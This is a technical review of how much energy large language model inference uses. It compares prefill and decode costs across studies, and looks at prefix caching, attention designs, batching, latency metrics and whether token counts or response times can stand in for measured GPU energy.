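Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, ran ten models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A10, a smaller data-centre GPU. The models either wrote short functions or answered multiple-choice questions about a body of code. The researchers matched timestamps to power samples and calculated how much of the energy went into prefill:

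| Task | Prompt tokens | Maximum output tokens | Prefill share across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function | 50–400 | 300 | 0.4–1.4% |
| The same, with two worked examples | 150–1,200 | 300 | 0.7–3.4% |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 60–410 | 2,000 | 0.1–1.5% |
| Question about code, one-letter answer | 4,000–8,000 | 10 | 65–84% |
| The same, with an explanation | 4,000–8,000 | 300 | 5–23% |

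The last two rows have almost the same prompts, but prefill took most of the energy when the answer was ten tokens long and less than a quarter when the model could write up to 300.

Solovyeva and Castor also found that a longer prompt increased the energy needed to generate each output token, by 1.3% to 51.8% depending on the model. For CodeLlama-7B, average decode energy rose from 5.21 J per token with short prompts to 7.97 J with prompts of about 5,500 tokens. Energy per token also rose over the course of an answer, with the last token of a 2,000-token output requiring as much as 20% more than the first.

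The paper plots energy token by token, but the team read the GPU's power only ten times a second, too slowly to measure single tokens. An A10 draws at most 150 W, so a token that uses 5.2 J takes at least 35 milliseconds, and the GPU can generate up to three tokens between readings. Solovyeva's slides on phase-level measurements, *Same Size, Different Costs*, give the rate as 100 readings a second. That would make little difference if the A10's sensor, like others of its generation, produces a new value only about every 100 milliseconds. The same limit casts doubt on a smaller finding that the second token can use an unusually large amount of energy. The paper suggests that the GPU needs time to settle after prefill, but a power reading that covers both the end of prefill and the start of generation would produce the same pattern.

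The main effect, that each token takes more energy to generate after a long prompt, holds despite this problem because it also appears in the published totals for whole answers. With a long prompt, CodeLlama used 258 J for a 10-token answer and 2,582 J for a 300-token answer, a difference of 2,324 J for 290 tokens, or 8.0 J each. With short prompts, it used 1,082 J for an average of 207 tokens, or 5.2 J each, even with prefill included. This subtraction needs no single-token readings and gives almost the same result as the timestamps.

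### Prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens

Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) measured much longer prompts in *The Real Cost of Context*. They argue that earlier work underestimated prefill because its prompts rarely exceeded 4,000 tokens, and they list studies with prompts of 8, 115 to 1,360, and 64 to 4,096 tokens.

They tested Mistral-Small-2603, a model with 119 billion parameters that uses about 6 billion of them for each token. They ran it in vLLM with chunked prefill on three sets of hardware: four H100s, two H200s and four H200s, each with batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Prompts ranged from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens in steps of 10,000, and answers were 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 tokens long. They repeated each of the 80 combinations of prompt and answer length 80 times.

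Each prompt began with a random number, so that the server could not reuse an earlier KV cache. Random sentences brought it to the required length, and a final instruction asked for a long answer, which the server cut off at the chosen number of tokens. The team polled the power of all the GPUs, integrated it over each request, and fitted this formula:

*E* = β₀ + β₁*I* + β₂*I*² + β₃*O* + β₄*IO*

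*E* is GPU energy, *I* the number of input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens. Each term has a plausible physical meaning:

- β₀ is a fixed overhead for each request.
- β₁*I* is the work that grows in proportion to the prompt, mainly multiplying its tokens by the model's weights.
- β₂*I*² is attention during prefill. Each prompt token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples this work.
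- β₃*O* is the basic cost of generating the answer.
- β₄*IO* is the extra cost of generating it after a long prompt, since every decode step reads the prompt's KV cache.

The team also tried terms in *O*² and *I*²*O*, but dropped them because they were not statistically significant. For two H200s at batch size 1, the published coefficients give, in watt-hours:

*E* = 0.0766 + 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ *I* + 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹ *I*² + 5.67 × 10⁻⁴ *O* + 8.59 × 10⁻⁹ *IO*

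A 500-token answer works out as follows:

| Term | 10,000 input tokens | 200,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed overhead | 0.077 Wh | 0.077 Wh |
| Input | 0.035 Wh | 0.694 Wh |
| Input squared | 0.010 Wh | 3.988 Wh |
| Output | 0.284 Wh | 0.284 Wh |
| Input × output | 0.043 Wh | 0.859 Wh |
| Total | 0.45 Wh | 5.90 Wh |

Lengthening the prompt from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, a factor of 20, raises the total energy by a factor of about 13. The two prefill terms' share of that total rises from 10% to 79%. The squared term is the smallest in the table for the shorter prompt, but it exceeds the linear one above about 35,000 tokens. The energy per output token also rises, from 2.4 J to 8.2 J.

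The prefill terms exceed the two output terms above about 58,000 input tokens for a 500-token answer, and above about 196,000 for a 2,000-token answer. A rule such as "prefill matters above 50,000 tokens" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the answer's length.

The team's corresponding formula for time gives 2.6 seconds for the shorter prompt and 17.9 seconds for the longer one. Average power across the two GPUs therefore rises from about 630 W to 1,190 W, as expected when prefill takes up a larger share of the time.

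After the team removed outliers, the formula explained 99.5% of the variation in energy for this configuration. A version with only a linear input term underestimates the measured energy beyond roughly 150,000 tokens, and a version with no input term predicts the same energy for every prompt length. But a close fit to the totals does not prove that each term equals the energy of one phase. The fixed overhead, about 276 J, is particularly uncertain because the team tested no prompt shorter than 10,000 tokens. The figures cover only the GPUs, and the published coefficients apply only when requests run one at a time.

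### Why the studies disagree about prefill

The two studies broadly agree when the Krupp formula is extended down to Wang and colleagues' prompt lengths. For a 256-token answer, the formula gives 0.222 Wh at 16 input tokens and 0.234 Wh at 2,048, a rise of about 5%. The absolute values mean little, because this extrapolates the formula to a different range and the studies used different models and GPUs. Still, prefill accounts for very little of the formula's energy estimate at 2,000 input tokens, although it dominates at 200,000.

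| Study | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16–2,048 | 256 | Total energy almost constant |
| Solovyeva and Castor | 50–8,000 | Up to 2,000 | Prefill share from 0.1% to 84%, depending on the task |
| Niu and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | Not fixed | Energy per token about three times as high for Llama 3 70B with the longest prompts |
| Ruf and Detyniecki | 256 to about 112,000 | 128 | Input tokens "effectively negligible" |
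| Krupp and colleagues | 10,000–200,000 | 500–2,000 | Prefill dominant for long prompts with short answers |

Ruf and Detyniecki found that an output token used about 750 times as much energy as an input token, but prefill still took more than half of the energy in their vLLM test because the prompts were long. They measured 1,005 J for the prefill of about 112,000 tokens, or 0.009 J each. At 750 times that, an output token used about 6.7 J, and the 128 output tokens used about 860 J in total.

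The same comparison works for Krupp and colleagues' measurements. According to their formula, at 200,000 input tokens, an output token uses about 100 times as much energy as the average input token. If the answer is 500 tokens long, the prompt has 400 times as many tokens, so prefill uses about four times as much energy as decode.

Batch size also affects the split between prefill and decode energy. Most of these studies ran one request at a time, which makes decode look unusually energy-intensive. Delavande and colleagues found that larger batches lowered decode energy per token but left prefill energy per processed token unchanged. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' run with 16 requests, an output token used roughly 40 times as much energy as an input token. Ruf and Detyniecki tested a similar 8-billion-parameter model one request at a time, also in a plain research runtime, and found a ratio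 of 155 to 220. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differ, but it suggests that prefill takes a larger share of the energy on a busy server than in single-request tests.

Niu and colleagues write the opposite, that large batches increase the decode share, but they publish no split by batch size to support it. They also assume that the work per output token does not change as the prompt grows, which conflicts with measurements by Solovyeva and Castor and by Krupp and colleagues.

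### What prefix caching changes

Prefix caching may explain why Ruf and Detyniecki's prefill used so little energy. They report that vLLM processed about 112,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B in 3.54 seconds on one A100. The A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision they used. At that rate, multiplying that many tokens by the model's weights would take about 5 seconds, and attention would add roughly 10 more. The GPU therefore can't have processed the whole prompt in the reported time.

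They built their prompts by repeating a text and cutting it to length, so each shorter prompt was the beginning of the longer ones. They also ran a warm-up before each measurement. If prefix caching was on, the server could have reused much of the KV cache from those earlier runs. Their plain baseline used seven to eight times as much energy for the same prompt, 7,600 J over 25.5 seconds, which is physically possible.

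Many applications depend on the savings from reusing the cache. A chat program or coding assistant often resends the whole conversation at every turn, with only a little new text at the end. Wang and colleagues tested prompts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, with up to 90% of the tokens already cached, and found that prefill time rose roughly in proportion to the number of uncached tokens.

For much longer prompts, the new tokens still have to attend to all the cached ones. If 190,000 of Krupp and colleagues' 200,000 input tokens are already in the cache, and this removes exactly the prefill energy of a 190,000-token prompt, prefill falls from 4.68 to 0.42 Wh. The total for a 500-token answer then falls from 5.90 to about 1.64 Wh. Most of what remains is the 1.14 Wh used for decode, which caching doesn't reduce because each output token still has to read the entire KV cache.

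Researchers need to report how they handled repeated text, because a server can reuse its cached computation for text it has already processed. Krupp and colleagues prevented this reuse, so their figures apply to prompts the server has not processed before. Yang and Armour cleared the cache between benchmarks but allowed reuse within each one, because servers in real use would also reuse cached computation.

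### What the attention design changes

How quickly the energy per output token rises depends on how the model stores its keys and values. Attention has several heads, each of which compares the current token with earlier ones in its own way. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share them, which shrinks the KV cache. Multi-head latent attention, used by Mistral-Small-2603, stores them in compressed form.

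Chkir and colleagues compared four models with 128 and 1,800 tokens of context. The longer context raised decode energy per token by 17 to 18% in the two models with multi-head attention, OPT-1.3B and Phi-3 Mini, but by only 3 to 4% in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, which use grouped-query attention. Prefill energy miscounted as decode energy cannot explain the difference, because Mistral-7B is the largest of the four and needs the most prefill work, yet its increase was small.

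The same division appears in Solovyeva and Castor's results. The four models whose output tokens became much more expensive, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Phi-3.5, all use multi-head attention, and the other six use grouped queries. Converting the published figures to a common scale brings the three studies close together:

| Attention design | Study | Extra decode energy per 1,000 tokens of context |
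|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | Chkir and colleagues | 10–11% |
| Multi-head | Solovyeva and Castor | 6–10% |
| Grouped-query | Chkir and colleagues | about 2% |
| Grouped-query | Solovyeva and Castor | 1–3% |
| Multi-head latent | Krupp and colleagues | 1.5% |

These percentages apply to one request at a time and depend partly on the software. For CodeLlama at 16-bit precision, a 5,500-token cache takes up about 2.9 GB, compared with 13.5 GB for the weights. Reading the cache once per step would add about a fifth to the memory traffic, but energy rose by half. Solovyeva and Castor used a general research library, which probably handles the cache less efficiently than a serving engine does.

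Sharing or compressing keys and values mainly helps decode. During prefill, every head still compares each prompt token with all the earlier ones, so the *I*² term remains. Sliding-window attention also reduces prefill work, because each token attends to only a fixed number of earlier tokens. Chkir and colleagues attribute part of Mistral-7B's flat result to it, but that model's window is 4,096 tokens and their longest sequences were about 2,000, so it could not have had any effect.

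Krupp and colleagues warn that models with sliding-window or linear attention may need a different formula. With a sliding window, prefill attention would grow in proportion to *I* rather than *I*² for prompts far longer than the window. Their estimate of 4.7 Wh to read 200,000 tokens could be much too high for these models.

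## Can token counts or generation time stand in for measured energy?

Token counts and generation time give good estimates of energy when the model, the GPU and the load stay the same, but neither is reliable for comparing different models or servers. They are convenient because commercial services usually report how many tokens an answer contained and anyone can time a response, while almost nobody outside the company can measure the server's power.

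### What each substitute assumes

Each substitute turns a quantity that is easy to observe into joules by multiplying it by a constant:

energy ≈ energy per token × number of tokens

energy ≈ power × time

On a server that generates steadily, energy per token equals power divided by throughput. Token counts can therefore stand in for measured energy only if this ratio stays fixed, though power and throughput may each change. For example, a GPU that draws 300 W at 1,000 tokens per second uses 0.3 J per token, and so does one that draws 600 W at 2,000 tokens per second.

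Generation time can stand in for measured energy only if power is constant. If the server works on several requests at once, the batch size must also be constant, because each request accounts for only a share of the power.

*Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), which proposes metering inference like electricity, proves that a token count can't be an exact proxy on a server that batches requests. Suppose each decode step reads *W* bytes of weights once, plus *K* bytes of KV cache for every request. Generating *T* tokens for each of *n* requests in one batch moves *T* × (*W* + *nK*) bytes. Serving the same requests one after another moves *nT* × (*W* + *K*) bytes, because the GPU reads the weights *n* times as often. The token counts are identical, so any fixed charge per token must be wrong in at least one case.

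Estimating energy from token counts can produce large errors when the actual batch size differs from the assumed one. Aun and colleagues fitted an energy formula for Llama-3.1-8B on a workstation GPU, based on prompt length, output length and context. The formula assumed a batch size of 32. When they replayed real traffic patterns, in which the average batch size ranged from 1.4 to 27, it underestimated energy by up to 70.5%. Adjusting it for the recorded batch size kept the error within 9%.

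### One model on one server

Token counts predict energy best when only the length of the text changes. Wang and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between output length and energy on their A100. *Offline Energy-Optimal LLM Serving* (Wilkins, Keshav and Mortier, 2024) estimates energy from input tokens, output tokens and the product of the two, with coefficients fitted separately for each combination of model and system.

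In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) obtained such coefficients from 10,000 conversations that ended with the user thanking the model. They ran Llama 3.1 8B at 32-bit precision on an H100, one request at a time. Their fit gives about 7.7 J of GPU energy for each output token, plus about 1 J for every 1,000 tokens of prompt. With these two coefficients, token counts predict the decode energy of other such conversations on the same machine quite well.

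The numbers don't transfer to other settings. Qwen 3 32B has four times as many parameters, yet Chung and colleagues measured only 0.151 to 0.312 J per token for it on a newer GPU with large batches. Applying the 7.7 J figure to that setup would overstate the energy by a factor of 25 to 50.

### A comparison of 86 models

Yang and Armour ran the largest test of whether token counts can rank different models by energy. They measured 86 open-weight checkpoints (published sets of model weights) from eleven model families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. The checkpoints were released between July 2024 and August 2026. Half were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the models can answer with or without a reasoning phase, and the researchers counted each mode separately, for a total of 134 configurations.

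Every configuration worked through the same seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Output limit, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 8K |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 1,000 | 16K |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198, asked twice | 32K |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 16K |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | Competition mathematics | 60, asked four times | 32K |
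| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 175 | 32K |
| BFCL v3 | Using software tools | 2,073 | 4K per turn |

The team used six hardware platforms. For the main comparison, the smallest models ran on an RTX 5090 desktop card, the mid-sized models on an RTX PRO 6000 and the largest on a server with eight H100s. The mid-sized models also ran on a pair of RTX A6000 cards, a GH200 and a GB10.

All runs used vLLM on a saturated server. The test program kept 1.5 times as many requests open as the server would process at once, so some requests were always waiting. The team integrated GPU power over each benchmark run after discarding the first 10% and the last 15%. Including the end of a run would raise the average, because the last long answers finish on a nearly empty server. The results therefore describe busy servers. When the team served seven of the configurations one request at a time on the H100s,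 energy per token was 6.6 times as high on average.

Token counts ranked the models by energy use only moderately well. In 18 to 24% of pairs, depending on the platform, the configuration that generated more tokens used less energy, whereas random guessing would get 50% of pairs wrong. On the RTX 5090, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B had nearly identical token counts but differed 23-fold in energy.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain that gap, since the larger model uses only about six times as many parameters per token. Memory probably also contributes. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma-3-12B's weights fill about 24 GB of a 32 GB card, which leaves little room for KV caches and forces the server to use small batches. Gemma-4-E2B's weights need about 10 GB.

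Token counts explained 60 to 85% of the variation in energy on a logarithmic scale, and predicted energy better than the number of parameters used per token. But much of their predictive power came from separating reasoning configurations, which generate many tokens, from the others. Within each group, differences in energy per token mattered about as much as differences in the number of tokens.

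Across configurations, excluding the top and bottom tenth, token counts varied by a factor of 6 to 14 and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10. The two were also almost uncorrelated, so the length of a model's answers is almost no help in predicting how much energy it uses per token.

Someone choosing an energy-efficient model by token count would often choose the wrong one. Yang and Armour call a configuration efficient if no other on the same platform scores at least as high with less energy. Across the three platforms, 25 configurations were efficient, but only ten of them still qualified when the researchers used token count instead of energy. Ranking by token count excluded models such as Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which writes many tokens but uses little energy for each, and favoured Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which writes relatively few tokens but uses about 3 J for each.

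### Reasoning modes and output limits

Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same weights answer the same questions on the same hardware with reasoning on or off. Across 44 such pairs, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. The median score rose by 4.5 points out of 100, but in eight pairs the score fell even though energy use rose.

How much reasoning helped depended on the model family. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and GLM models 12.0, while Qwen models lost 0.7. Part of Qwen's loss came from the output limits in the table above. With reasoning on, the share of answers that hit the limit rose from 3% to 17% across all models, and it was 25 to 62% for the four Qwen configurations with the largest losses. An answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong, although the server had already used the energy to generate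 it.

Yang and Armour then reran four reasoning configurations with token limits of up to 128K. Raising the limit beyond 32K improved scores on the 2026 AIME problems by 7 to 25 points and on LiveCodeBench by 6 to 21 points, but used 1.1 to 6.1 times the energy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the four on AIME at 32K and first at the highest limit.

The final doubling of the output limit took far less energy per additional AIME point for some models than for others. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh for each additional point, and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh. An energy figure for a reasoning model is therefore hard to interpret without the output limit.

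The factor of 3.7 is much smaller than the 25-fold difference that Chung and colleagues found between conversation and graduate-level science questions. Their comparison changed the task as well as the mode, and conversational replies are short. The science answers had about ten times as many tokens, so an estimate of the difference that assumed a fixed energy per token would have been too low by a factor of about 2.5.

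### Why late tokens use more energy

Most of that missing factor comes from the KV cache. In the four reruns with high output limits, generating a token near the end of the longest answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating one in the first 8K tokens.

A server can hold fewer requests at once when each has a longer cache. With memory for a million tokens, it can hold 250 requests of 4,000 tokens each but only 25 of 40,000, so fewer requests share each read of the model's weights. If the model's attention covers the whole context, the server also has more cache to read for each request.

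Yang and Armour's server logs fit this account. The caches stayed close to the memory limit throughout, while the number of requests running at once fell to 19–37% of its initial level. Throughput fell to 19–46% of its initial level, but GPU power fell only to 78–94%. Energy per token is power divided by throughput, so a server at 94% of its initial power and 19% of its initial throughput uses 4.9 times as much energy per token as it did initially.

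Measurements of Qwen 3 32B roughly separate the effect of cache length from that of batch size. At a batch size of 128, Chung and colleagues measured 0.209 J per token in conversation and 0.312 J on the science questions, which used 1.5 times as much because their caches were longer. The short conversations also left enough memory for a batch size of 512, which lowered their energy per token by a further factor of 1.4, to 0.151 J.

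Later tokens also take more energy when the batch size stays constant. Vellaisamy and colleagues fixed it at 16 and had Llama-3.1-8B generate answers of up to 8,192 tokens on an H200. Average energy per token was 0.55 J in the shortest run, 1.39 J at 4,096 tokens and 2.36 J at 8,192. Subtracting the 4,096-token run's total energy from the 8,192-token run's gives about 3.3 J per token for the second half of the longest answers.

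That rise is probably steeper than on a production server, because the team ran most tests without FlashAttention, a method that computes attention with much less memory traffic. When they used it on a smaller model, with 2,048-token prompts and 16 requests, energy per token fell by 52%.

### Tokens are not equal amounts of text

The same number of tokens may also represent different amounts of text in two models. A tokenizer encodes strings that were common in its training text as single tokens and splits rare ones into pieces. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers by characters per token. The highest and lowest differed by about 20 to 50% on essays, code, web pages and similar text, and by 100% on strings of digits and emojis.

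Converting words to tokens adds another error. A common rule of thumb is that one token equals 0.75 English words. For the 10,000 most common words, Roberts and colleagues found averages closer to 0.6 words per token with the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers, while the Claude and Gemini tokenizers stayed well above 0.75 for the 5,000 most common. For words picked at random from a large English dictionary, the averages were 0.35 to 0.45.

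The choice of tokenizer can change token counts far more in other languages than in English. Aun and colleagues ran 16 tokenizers on the same 1,012 sentences in 18 languages. The largest count was 1.22 times the smallest for English, but more than five times the smallest for Tamil and Khmer. Llama 3's tokenizer needed 7.65 times as many tokens for the Tamil sentences as for the English ones, while Gemma 3's needed 1.47 times as many.

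These differences distort comparisons of energy per token. Suppose two models both use 0.4 J per token, but one splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. Writing the passage takes 400 J with the first and 560 J with the second. For English text, an error of this size is small compared with the 3- to 10-fold range of energy per token that Yang and Armour found. For Tamil, the error could change which model appears more efficient. Energy per request needs no correction because it already includes any extra tokens. Energy per character is an alternative when the texts differ in length.

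### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many commercial reasoning models show users only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning tokens are invisible but take up space in the context and are billed as output, according to company documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In the paper's sample request, the service reported 2,624 reasoning tokens.

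Hidden tokens use as much energy as visible ones, so an estimate that leaves them out can miss most of the total. At Qwen 3 32B's 0.312 J per token, 2,624 tokens would take about 820 J. An estimate has to use the usage figures that the service returns, because running the visible answer through a tokenizer gives too low a count.

Users have to trust the token counts that providers report. *CoIn* (2025) notes that hidden tokens often account for most of the price, and that a provider could inflate their number without the customer noticing. It proposes that an outside auditor check the count against fingerprints of the tokens, and its system detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. An inflated count would also raise any energy estimate based on it.

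### Energy per token, per request or per correct answer

Researchers also have to choose what to divide measured energy by. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) explains that energy per token appeals to data-centre operators because it relates electricity to the work a machine does, which power alone does not, and converts easily into cost or emissions per token.

The trouble is that energy per token can improve while each request uses more energy. Vellaisamy and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a batch of *B* requests that each produce *N* tokens:

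energy of the batch = fixed energy + *N* × energy per decode step

energy per token = fixed energy / (*B* × *N*) + energy per decode step / *B*

The fixed energy, which includes prefill, does not depend on *N*, so the first term of the second formula shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, while the total energy keeps rising. In the team's runs with Llama-3.2-1B, longer answers cut energy per token to a tenth but raised the energy of the whole batch fivefold. An operator who looked only at energy per token would conclude that the longer answers were ten times as efficient.

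The first formula was fitted to runs of 10, 128 and 512 tokens. Its estimates were within 1% for the 512-token runs but off by up to 39% for the 10-token runs. Energy per token starts to rise again for answers of several thousand tokens.

Energy per output token is hard to interpret when answers are very short. The highest value Vellaisamy and colleagues measured was 84.8 J per output token, for a model that read an 8,192-token prompt and wrote ten tokens. Most of that energy probably went into reading the prompt. Counting only output tokens also fails to account for this energy when the prompt is long.

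Energy per request avoids these problems and is the natural unit for a user or an emissions estimate. But it ignores answer quality, so a model that stops after one sentence will look efficient even if it hasn't answered the question. Dividing total energy by the number of correct answers accounts for quality. Yang and Armour found that 29 configurations answered at least 80% of AIME problems correctly. Among these, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh for gpt-oss-120b on one GPU to 50 Wh for GLM-4.7 on eight, so part of the 33-fold difference is due to hardware.

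Energy per correct answer can reward a model for giving up early. Vellaisamy and colleagues limited the reasoning of several models to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and gave them 500 mathematics questions, one at a time, on an H200. Dividing their energy per question by accuracy gives the last column:

| Model | Reasoning limit | Correct | Energy per question | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
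| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 25.4% | 246 J | 968 J |
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 39.0% | 796 J | 2,042 J |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 68.2% | 1,846 J | 2,706 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 9.2% | 515 J | 5,600 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 256 | 21.4% | 978 J | 4,570 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 36.0% | 2,567 J | 7,132 J |

Qwen3-8B uses the least energy per correct answer when it fails three quarters of the questions. That doesn't make this the best way to run the model, because wrong answers take effort to recognise and have consequences, and a model that fails a hard question once will often fail it again. The ratio also becomes unstable at low accuracy. Energy per correct AIME answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh across all of Yang and Armour's configurations, but the maximum fell to 50 Wh once they excluded models that got fewer than 5% right.

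For this reason, they report score and energy separately. This is the safest choice when a benchmark provides a score. Many ordinary requests have no single correct answer, and for those it is best to report energy per request with the numbers of input and output tokens.

### When time works

Generation time is a good substitute for measured energy on one GPU under a steady load. In a master's thesis also titled *Towards Green AI*, Basta (2026) tested ten ways of compressing model weights to 4 or 8 bits. Energy closely followed running time, and he concludes that making a model faster is in practice a reliable way to reduce its energy use.

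Generation time gives a better energy estimate when prefill and decode each have their own power figure, because power differs between the two phases. On an H100, Delavande and colleagues found that average power was 684 W in prefill and 293 W in decode, and stayed nearly constant within each phase. Their paper also gives separate formulas for time and energy. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 250-token answer, the time formulas give 0.35 seconds of prefill and 6.6 seconds of decode. Multiplying these times by the average power in each phase gives 237 J for prefill and 1,921 J for decode. The energy formulas give 236 J and 2,158 J, so the time-based estimate is almost exact for prefill and about 11% too low for decode.

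One average power figure is enough to convert running time into energy only if the mix of prompt processing and token generation stays the same. In Krupp and colleagues' tests on one pair of GPUs, average power nearly doubled as the prompt grew from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens.

### Time as a guide to other people's servers

Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested whether response times could reveal the energy use of a commercial service. They used Mistral-7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo, which Mistral offers both as downloadable weights and through its API. They assumed that a well-utilized GPU draws roughly constant power. Under that assumption, the service's energy use equals the average power of a comparable local GPU multiplied by the service's response time.

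The team ran the same 100 prompts ten times on each of six NVIDIA GPUs, in batches of eight, and ten times through the API at different hours of the day. The API returned much shorter answers, totalling about 111,000 tokens for Mistral-7B against 286,000 to 328,000 locally, so the team compared time per token. Through the API, Mistral-NeMo took about as long per token as it did on the local H100 and H200 GPUs, and Mistral-7B took slightly longer. The team concluded that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy.

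Their local measurements support a narrower conclusion. Dividing the published totals for Mistral-7B by the number of tokens gives:

| GPU | Time per token | Energy per token | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 8.5 ms | 3.8 J | 446 W |
| A100, 80 GB | 8.1 ms | 4.0 J | 490 W |
| A100, plug-in card | 8.8 ms | 3.4 J | 388 W |
| H100 | 5.1 ms | 3.9 J | 758 W |
| H100, plug-in card | 5.6 ms | 3.3 J | 586 W |
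| H200 | 4.8 ms | 3.7 J | 785 W |

Running time is a good guide to energy use on a single GPU, since each GPU's time and energy varied little over the ten runs, but it is a poor guide for comparing GPUs. The H200 took little more than half as long per token as the slowest A100 but used slightly more energy because it drew twice the power. Estimating a service's energy use from its response time would therefore also require knowing which GPU it used.

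The absolute values are doubtful because every average in the last column is above the GPU's rated maximum, which is 400 W for the H100 plug-in card. Krupp and colleagues attribute the excess to auxiliary components, but NVIDIA's power limit for a plug-in card already covers the whole board. CarbonTracker, the software they used, may have added energy for other equipment.

The API estimate for Mistral-7B is about 100 Wh per run if it uses the measured energy of the H100 plug-in card, but about 62 Wh if it assumes 90% of the card's rated power. Nobody outside Mistral can check either number, because matching response times show only that the speeds are similar. Krupp and colleagues warn in their later work on long prompts that different hardware, power or serving arrangements can produce similar times.

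### When faster answers use more energy

Even when the GPU is known, a faster response can use more energy. Spreading a model over more GPUs shortens the response time, but several GPUs then draw power at once. Chung and colleagues found that moving GPT-OSS 120B from one GPU to two at the same batch size made it faster but increased its energy use. They also compared models at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. At batch sizes of 17 to 64, the 8-bit version was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only six.

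Batch size causes the largest errors. In *Balancing Sustainability And Performance* (2026), larger batches cut the energy use of Qwen 2.5-1.5B by 81%, while the delay in generating tokens rose by more than 400%. Multiplying that delay by a fixed power would show energy use rising more than fivefold, even though it fell.

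## How do batching and response-time limits change the energy of an answer?

Serving more requests at once lowers the energy of each answer but makes each user wait longer. Operators therefore usually set a limit on response time and run the largest batch that stays within it. The energy of an answer depends on how tight the limit is, how the operator measures response time, and how many requests fit in the GPU's memory. Batching also makes it harder to attribute energy to a single answer, because one power reading covers many requests.

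### Where the timer starts and stops

A timer in the user's program, called the client, measures the full time from sending the request to receiving the first token. A timer on the server excludes network time, and also excludes queueing time if it starts only when the GPU begins work. Suppose a message takes 80 milliseconds to cross the internet in each direction, and a request waits 600 milliseconds in a queue before a prefill of 200 milliseconds. The time to first token is 960 milliseconds measured at the client, 800 at the server's entrance, and 200 from the start of prefill.

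In *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) start the timer when the request arrives, before any queueing. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) sent requests from a separate machine in the same cluster. Their times include queueing but not delays from the public internet, which are unrelated to the software they were testing.

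Users often never see a reasoning model's first token, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) adds a "time to first visible token". If a model generates 2,000 hidden tokens at 25 milliseconds each, the user waits 50 seconds longer than the standard time to first token.

### Medians, percentiles and test traffic

Response times vary a lot within a run, and a median or mean can hide the slow ones. If 94 of 100 requests get their first token in 0.3 seconds and the other six wait 8 seconds, the median is 0.3 seconds and the mean is 0.76 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests get their first token, is 8 seconds. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) recommends setting limits on the 99th percentile rather than the mean. It calls the throughput a server achieves while meeting its limits "goodput".

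Another summary, normalised latency, divides the total response time by the number of output tokens. A request that queues for 20 seconds and then produces 1,000 tokens in another 20 seconds scores 40 milliseconds per token, which looks fast despite the wait. Agrawal and colleagues give a more extreme case from the evaluation of LoongServe, a system for very long prompts, where latencies of hundreds of milliseconds per input token meant waiting thousands to tens of thousands of seconds for the first token.

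The way a test program sends requests also affects the result. A closed-loop program sends a new request only when an earlier one finishes, so an overloaded server receives less work and its delays look acceptable. An open-loop program sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Yang and Armour's energy tests were closed-loop, since they always kept a fixed surplus of requests open. This is a good way to measure energy at full batch size, but the response times it produces are a poor guide to what users would experience.

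### When response time measures the queue

When a server is near its maximum load, a small difference in capacity can change response time greatly. Anwar and Keshvadi compared two serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, running Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA L4, a small data-centre GPU. With default settings, vLLM's median time to first token was up to 64 times SGLang's. Part of the gap came from chunked prefill, which SGLang used by default on this GPU and the tested version of vLLM did not.

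With chunked prefill on in both engines, throughput differed by only 4.6% at the load where the gap in capacity had been largest, but vLLM's median time to first token was still 12.3 times the other engine's.

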